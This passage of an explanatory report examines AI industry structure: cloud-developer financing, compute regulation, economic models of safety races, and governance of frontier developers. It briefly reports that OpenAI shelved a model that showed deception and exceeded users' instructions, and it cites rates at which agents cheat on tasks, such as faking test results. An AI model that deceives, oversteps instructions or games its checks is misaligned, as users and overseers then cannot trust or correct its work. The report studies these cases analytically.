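| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. The cloud companies were largely paying for their shares with computing. This also limited their losses if a developer failed. One cloud company wrote internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. At least one company has said publicly that different teams negotiate the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggest that several companies see the two as linked. One listed the prospect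 of a large cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership.

The developers got scarce chips at a discount. Google was publicly offering about 56% off some chips to customers who committed for three years, and FTC staff found that some developers' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones. The study did not cover what other large customers negotiated privately, so it cannot show that the developers paid less than everyone else.

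In return, the cloud companies got financial stakes in the developers, and some contracts also gave them a share of the developer's revenue and the right to test or sell its models. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. All three cloud companies were developing models that might compete with their partners'. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

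At least one contract also effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. A developer bound by such a term might need its partner's agreement before trying out a risky new model on a small group of its own customers.

Changing cloud providers was also slow. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its software to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so 17 months later.

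### Looser contracts and the ChatGPT users' lawsuit

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has since weakened. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and reaffirmed this role in 2023. Under new terms in October 2025, OpenAI could run some products on any cloud. But OpenAI said products it developed with other companies still had to run on Microsoft's cloud if customers reached them through an API, the interface that lets one program use another.

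The agreement Microsoft announced in April 2026 went much further. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally appear on Microsoft's first. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and other technology until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, but Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) notes that the change allows OpenAI to make deals with competing cloud providers such as Amazon.

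Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments would also have ended once experts verified that it had achieved AGI. The payments no longer depend on technical progress, so the two companies have one less financial reason to argue about what counts as AGI.

A group of ChatGPT subscribers had already sued Microsoft over the exclusivity in California in October 2025. They alleged that Microsoft had used its control of OpenAI's computing to restrict a competitor's output and keep its prices high (*Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation complaint*). They said that ChatGPT had cost 100 to 200 times as much as competing services for the same amount of text during a price war in February 2025. They wanted triple damages and an order that could force Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business (Mealey's, *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership*, 2025). Microsoft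 replied that any harm to the subscribers was indirect and speculative (Miller, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, 2026).

In September 2026 the judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A dismissal before trial depends on whether the complaint makes a valid legal claim, so it does not settle whether the exclusivity raised prices. The subscribers' comparison with the cheapest competitors is weak evidence that it did. OpenAI's prices fell steeply while Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. They might have fallen faster if OpenAI could have bought computing elsewhere, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

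### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which then spends it on the supplier's products. For example, when Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023, Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Suppose this computing costs Amazon $2.8 billion to provide. Amazon invests $4 billion and gets the same amount back in sales, so its shares in Anthropic cost it only the $2.8 billion it spends on the computing. It also reports $4 billion of cloud revenue.

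Anthropic later committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips too. Grogan reports that Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion by February 2026, using internal models because Anthropic's shares had no market price. Grogan argues that such deals inflated the whole industry. An ordinary investor wants a startup to keep its computing bill low, but a high bill benefits an investor that also sells the computing. High bills make it look as though nobody else could afford to compete, which justifies a higher valuation in the next funding round.

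The incentive is real, but Grogan overstates it by treating it as the reason training became so expensive. Google and Meta pay for their own laboratories' computing and gain nothing from selling it to themselves, yet both have built up about as much computing capacity as the startups. Outside investors have also been able to judge Anthropic's value for themselves since its share offering in November. The more serious danger is that a supplier's investments and sales depend on the same customer. If people stopped paying for Claude, Amazon would lose one of its biggest cloud customers just as its shares in Anthropic lost value.

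### Capital spending and the pressure to release

The companies that own the data centres are spending heavily in anticipation of demand for AI. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or up to $740 billion in total. According to the FTC report, Alphabet spent $13 billion and Microsoft $19 billion in one quarter of 2024. The 2026 plans are roughly four times that rate for Alphabet and more than double it for Microsoft.

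Much of the money for future years is already committed. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reported a Bloomberg count of future commitments by these four companies and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. By then, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

Debt and lease payments fall due whether or not a data centre earns anything, and its chips lose value as better ones come out, so delay is expensive. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost over $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $3 billion a month. If a developer with bills of that size spent an extra month on safety testing, it could still use most of its chips for research and for serving older models. The delay would therefore cost it the extra revenue that the new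 model would have earned, rather than the full monthly bill. But a developer that borrowed or signed leases on the assumption that this revenue would arrive on time is less able to wait.

Cloud companies have a similar interest in early release. They earn rent when customers use a model and, under some contracts, a share of the developer's revenue. These incentives do not prove that debt has caused any particular model to be released too soon. A cloud company would also suffer if its partner's model did serious harm.

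### Compute as a point of regulation

The scarcity of suppliers helps governments regulate AI. Anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, but very few factories can make advanced chips, and they all use machines from a single company, ASML. Rules that bind ASML and the chipmaker TSMC therefore affect developers everywhere, including those in countries unwilling to pass AI safety laws.

US export controls already work this way. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. The US relaxed its chip rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change did not cover Nvidia's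 newer, more powerful chips.

ASML's sales suggest that export controls have reduced China's access to chipmaking machines but not ended it. China's share of the machines ASML sold fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Chinese chipmakers were still buying dozens of machines for making older kinds of chip, and unofficial suppliers were reportedly upgrading some of them. The fall is hard to interpret because Chinese companies may have bought extra machines in 2024, fearing tighter rules.

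China's chip industry has also kept growing. SMIC's revenue rose by 20% in one quarter of 2026, though TrendForce attributes this mainly to consumer electronics, memory and the supporting chips in AI servers, rather than to processors that train models. Chinese developers remain close to the frontier despite export controls, at least on cybersecurity tasks, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is only months behind. Such controls can make computing scarcer and more expensive for a country, but they cannot stop its developers from using what they have more efficiently.

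Limits on dangerous training runs would need more information than export controls do. An export licence covers who receives a chip, while a limit on training runs depends on what the owner does with thousands of chips after delivery. Cloud companies can observe some of this, so a government might ask them to report their largest customers' training runs. Google and Microsoft would then be monitoring their competitors for the government. FTC staff were already concerned about how much sensitive information cloud companies received from their partners.

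### The suppliers' veto

Scarcity also gives suppliers power over who can compete. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. According to another internal document, a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of the chips, at steep discounts, which had led to hoarding. One developer told reporters that it was "literally not possible to get access" without an existing contract or payment in advance. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, warned that the partnerships could deprive startups of what they needed to build AI.

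None of this proves that a cloud company has turned away a developer to protect its own models or its partner's. Anthropic rents computing from two of its competitors. A cloud company with idle chips loses money by refusing a good customer, but when chips are scarce it loses almost nothing, because another customer will rent the chips. TSMC's full production lines and ASML's order backlog suggest that the shortage has not ended.

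A new entrant today would need much more money than one in 2024, and would also have to persuade suppliers to sell it chips that existing customers want. Korinek and Vipra saw xAI's rapid rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market, which was a reasonable conclusion in 2024.

A supplier's power to exclude a developer is most dangerous when the supplier also has a reason to use it. TSMC could harm a developer more than any single cloud company could, but it does not sell AI models and has little to gain from favouring one developer over another. A developer refused by one cloud company can try the other five, but most of them have their own models or large investments in someone else's. Suppliers further up the chain are starting to invest in particular developers too. In 2025, ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral AI, a French developer.

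## Does competition make developers less careful?

Competition may give a developer a reason to release a model early, as rent and debt do. Many safety researchers fear a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety work because it expects the others to do so. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if all of them were careful, but each gains by being slightly less careful than the rest. The severity of the problem depends on how much speed a developer gains by being less careful and how much it wants to be first. Researchers have modeled this tradeoff formally since 2013.

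### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins and is the only one to build its AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

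A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and will help it instead. A developer that meant this would have an enmity near 0 towards such a project.

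Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. (The paper writes the lead as ∆.) Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and its expected payoff is then also just below s − d. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

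s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, d/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. In the second case, the follower expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing and no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from winning, so it has nothing to gain by cutting safety further. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

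Dafoe asked in 2018 whether races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. In this model, the winner's AI does become more dangerous, even though the follower never wins. A leader whose margin is at least as large as the teams' enmity can be completely safe without losing the race.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. If everyone's capability is public and µ is below e, the average chance of disaster is therefore

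1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

The paper also covers higher values of µ and teams that know less. This table uses the paper's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race, while a team without this information has to consider all the cases in which the same cut would make no difference.

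Adding teams always increases the danger when capabilities are public or completely unknown, which is one reason the paper favours encouraging teams to merge. More teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

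These results depend on some strong assumptions, such as that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous weapon. In its model, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 98% chance when m = 20.

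Races are usually more dangerous when leads matter more and luck matters less, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. States that learn about each other may find that they are close and cut safety, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut it. When luck matters a good deal, the second effect is larger, so public information is safer than private information, which partly reverses the earlier finding. Public information is riskier only when small leads nearly settle the race.

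The model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first. An essay in Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line. Racing ahead often speeds up rivals, who copy the leader's discoveries. The success of fast followers so far supports this. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, developers should have low enmity and little reason to take risks.

The best reply to Lawfare is that AI could speed up AI research enough to put the leader out of reach, which would create something like a finish line. The effect on safety depends on whether developers believe this. A company that expects the next two years to settle the contest will behave as though enmity is high, even if its expectation is wrong.

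### Why safer technology can invite more risk

Armstrong and colleagues study how careful teams will be when the technology is fixed, while Robert Trager and four co-authors study what happens when it becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates their model with an imagined breakthrough that lets every developer align many of its systems cheaply. In this scenario, the systems that companies release several years later are as risky as before.

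This can happen because of risk compensation, which is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Each developer trades off safety against performance. The breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but it also lets a developer build something more powerful at the same risk. A developer that expects its rivals to do this has to follow or lose customers. Drivers also take more risks when they wear seat belts, but this normally cancels only part of the safety benefit, while competition between developers can cancel all of it.

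Some developers, however, may already be pushing performance as far as is practical. In the model, these developers can't respond to safer systems by pushing further, so every safety improvement reduces the risk. Safety research therefore helps most when developers are reckless, and small improvements may not reduce the risk from developers that are already fairly cautious. In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

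*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of risk compensation in a simulated race between three developers. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if no developer changed speed. But the developers respond by raising the share of their compute used to make models more capable from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Their response cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, compared with all of it in the thought experiment, which suggests that safety research is still worth doing in a race.

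### How much danger does each extra developer add?

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability. Developers choose what share of their compute to spend on going faster. Each keeps speeding up until the risk that one more month of delay would remove is as large as a hurdle. For a developer in a race, the hurdle is

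Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, π is the winner's share of the industry's eventual value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning. A rule that applied to the whole industry would have a hurdle of only r.

The two terms of the formula describe different failures. The first term, Nr, is larger than r because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects the contest: a head start is worth a lot to a developer, but the industry gains nothing because the prize is only taken from another developer. With three developers, Gan's values give 0.75% for the first term and 7.5% for the second, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

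| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures in this table depend on Gan's assumptions, including the size of the gap between racing and a common rule. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. His more useful result is that developers would move much more slowly if they ignored the harm to others but were not in a contest. The three developers would then spend 0.33% of their compute on capability research, and the risk would be 12%.

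How much of the added risk is due to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after developers bear the full danger of their own research. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%. Each problem makes the other worse, so policies that made developers pay for harm would also weaken the incentive to race for the prize.

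Adding a developer in Gan's model also adds that developer's compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and still finds that more firms mean more speed and less safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, whereas in smaller markets they expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

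The effect of restricting compute depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a small market, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, but in a large market they spend too little and it is more dangerous. A government that rationed chips without knowing which kind of market it had could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. The critical size depends on the value of the prize and the likelihood of disaster, and experts disagree widely about both.

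This work could also explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They may sincerely prefer a slower race but be unwilling to slow down alone. On this view, they call for regulation partly because it would restrain their competitors.

### When self-interest slows a race

In other models, competitors restrain themselves without being forced to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Wanting to stay in business is therefore enough to make them hold back, even if they don't care about the public.

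Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to advance faster than safety knowledge. When the danger is low, they always race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both may race or both may wait. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms both make waiting more likely. A technology that everyone knows to be extremely dangerous is therefore easier to control than one that is moderately dangerous, or one whose danger the firms doubt.

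*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simpler game with the same three outcomes. Two careful developers get an average payoff of 59 each. A careless developer facing a careful one gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster, while the careful one gets 5.4. Two careless developers get 68 each, again if they avoid disaster. Mutual care is stable only if carelessness carries at least a 51.5% chance of disaster, and mutual carelessness is stable up to a 92.1% chance. At a 40% risk of disaster, which most people would consider appalling, each developer still gets a higher average payoff by being careless, whatever the other does.

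Players in the experiment turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the danger comes from the leader's fear of a close rival, but the experiment is evidence that a developer well behind may also take risks it would not take if it were ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal models makes restraint easier. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to abandon restraint. The 2013 paper by Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because its teams choose a safety level once and can never respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can respond, which is closer to an industry in which developers release new models every few weeks and can watch what the others do.

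Competition can make developers too slow to release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, which encourages haste. But if the two systems are alike, the second firm can learn from the first one's accidents. When private testing reveals little, each may wait for the other to go first, even though they would earn more in total by releasing together.

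In one model of competing AI developers, firms release too early when the technology is unlikely to be unsafe. As the chance that it is unsafe rises, they wait too long instead, and eventually no firm would release early under any arrangement. Premature release is more likely overall when firms' systems are similar, because a firm whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain from releasing first. Today's leading AI systems are built in broadly similar ways.

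### The race to the top

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls this a race to the top. He means setting an example that rivals would be worse off ignoring, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He accepts that commercial pressure for a race to the bottom is "very real", but thinks this kind of influence is a powerful way to counteract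 it.

Amodei also admits that the approach has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, because others pay more attention to it, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is not a neutral judge of this. The drawback is also easier to see than the benefit, because a rival can respond to a better model by speeding up within weeks, while outsiders mostly cannot see how one company's safety practices influence another.

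The spread of written safety policies is the best public evidence for his view. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind the following May. But governments were asking for such policies in the same months, around the AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread came from competition for staff.

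The same difficulty arises with the newer practice of giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies do this, and committed Anthropic to it. Later that month Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps. The White House influenced this at least as much as job applicants did.

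In these examples, such as publishing a policy or admitting an evaluator, a developer spends money and gives up some privacy but does not have to give up its place in the race. A developer that slows down does lose its place, and economists disagree about whether its rivals would slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to if the developer can convincingly commit to more safety. In Gan's model, the answer depends on how much of the industry's value goes to the winner. With his central figures, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint by one developer and only partly match a large one. The race to the top is therefore most believable for practices that developers can copy with little sacrifice and that recruits can easily see.

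### What developers have done

The strongest recent example of restraint is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

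OpenAI had slowed down before, with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work eleven days later, shortly after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the company's critical level for cybersecurity.

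These decisions disprove the extreme claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to sacrifice much for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had already launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that month, so it had plenty of other models to sell. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. The faults were also bad for business, because few companies want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be whether a developer would cancel a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

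xAI's release of Grok 4 points the other way. The company launched the model on 9 July 2025 and called it the most intelligent in the world, but did not publish a safety report on it until 20 August. xAI was then a young company trying to catch up, so its conduct fits the experimental finding about developers that fall behind. A missing report does not prove that the tests were missing, though, and an adviser to xAI said at the time that the company had run some. Nor is it clear that catching up was the reason. Google, which had far more money and a much longer history in AI, had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring some weeks before its safety report. OpenAI published a report on GPT-5 on the day of its launch that August, in the same market.

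Events after the Grok 4 launch give some support to Amodei's view. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and a report appeared within weeks, though it may already have been in preparation.

Changes to companies' written policies provide more direct evidence, because the companies name their competitors as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and then announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that making such a commitment alone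 made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

The companies' stated reasons match the reasoning that the race models predict, but they may not be the real reasons. A company that found a rule expensive or badly designed would also have an interest in blaming its rivals. OpenAI's clause sets out what the company may do, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. There is also a reasonable argument for both changes. If other developers carry on regardless, a careful developer that stops may give up its influence without making anyone much safer. In Gan's simulations, too, restraint by one developer achieves far less than a common rule. But any developer can make this argument, including the one that started the race.

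In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan compared how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

These developers all sell to much the same customers, so competition alone cannot explain a difference of more than sixtyfold. A developer's position in the race may matter more, since the Grok models have trailed the leaders. But one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as the other, even though both came from the same company, with the same owners and rivals. Developers' choices about individual models, such as how much to train and test each one, seem to matter at least as much as the market. The comparison also cannot show whether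 all the rates would be lower or higher if there were only one developer.

Cheating is also the kind of fault that competition is most likely to correct. A customer whose coding agent fakes its test results will eventually notice and can switch suppliers, and a public ranking makes the choice easier. It is much harder for customers to tell whether a developer has spent enough time checking that its model will not help someone attack a hospital, and most of them would not be harmed by such an attack.

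## Does it matter who owns and controls a frontier developer?

Customers can rarely tell how carefully a developer has tested a model, so testing depends largely on who inside the company can insist on more of it. The chief executive usually decides how much to do. Company law determines who can overrule that decision and whose interests they must consider.

### What boards, shareholders and charters can do

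A board of directors can hire, fire and give orders to the chief executive. If most directors vote to hold back a model, the managers must comply. But directors meet only occasionally, and much of what they know about a model comes from the managers they supervise.

In Delaware, where most large American companies register, shareholders elect directors and vote on major changes such as mergers, but they do not run the company. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to settle these matters alone. Such a shareholder cannot order the company to release a model, but can usually replace directors who refuse.

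A charter is the legal document that sets out a company's purpose and the voting rights of its shares. It is good at reserving decisions for particular people, because a court can easily check who was entitled to vote. It is much worse at forcing a company to be careful, because someone has to sue and a judge has to decide what a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" required. The board and shareholders can usually amend it, too. (OpenAI's Charter of 2018 is a statement of principles and not a charter in this sense.)

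A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the stated benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

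Benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who choose to give up profit, and rarely compels them to. Under Delaware law, directors meet their duty to balance profit against other interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A hospital harmed by a model could not sue on this ground, though it might have other legal claims. Since 2020, a simple majority of shareholder votes has been enough to turn a benefit corporation back into an ordinary company, unless its charter sets a higher bar. Elon Musk's xAI, once a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024.

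### Who controls the leading developers

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | A trust elects four directors, and the founders control the vote for three |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
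| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta, an ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who held 84% of it in May 2024 |

At four of the six developers, one or two people can choose the board. DeepMind tried to avoid this. After Google bought it in 2014, its leaders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. xAI became less independent when it merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and its investors now hold shares in a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

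DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. It therefore had no outside investors pressing it for revenue, which may help explain why it could give away its models. But this freedom came from a rich owner, and the company had no independent body that could overrule him.

### Anthropic's board and the founders' share

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. In November 2026 the company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), between 6% and 7% of the company. Those shares have one vote each but give their holders almost no control over the company.

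Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in the company, elects four directors, one of whom needs an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three by general vote. According to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), these three are the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and someone the company had not yet named in September.

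The trust has room for five trustees. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, was an early trustee but left in 2024 to work for the US government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

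The trust has not always used its power to elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. Only the trust could have filled it. In early October the trust had therefore elected only three of the six sitting directors, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

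The founders' power comes from a single share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the general vote. It is held by a company that seven co-founders own: the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. It decides the vote for the three remaining directors and on other matters that go to shareholders generally, such as a merger. The founders can therefore block a sale of the company, but they cannot force one through alone, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger first.

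Four of the seven founders have to agree on how to use the share. If they cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that holding. After doing so, they would control the general vote while owning about 2% of the stock.

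A founder leaves the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Founder control ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two who agree could still direct the share. After founder control ends, ordinary shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually.

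### How the trust can lose its power

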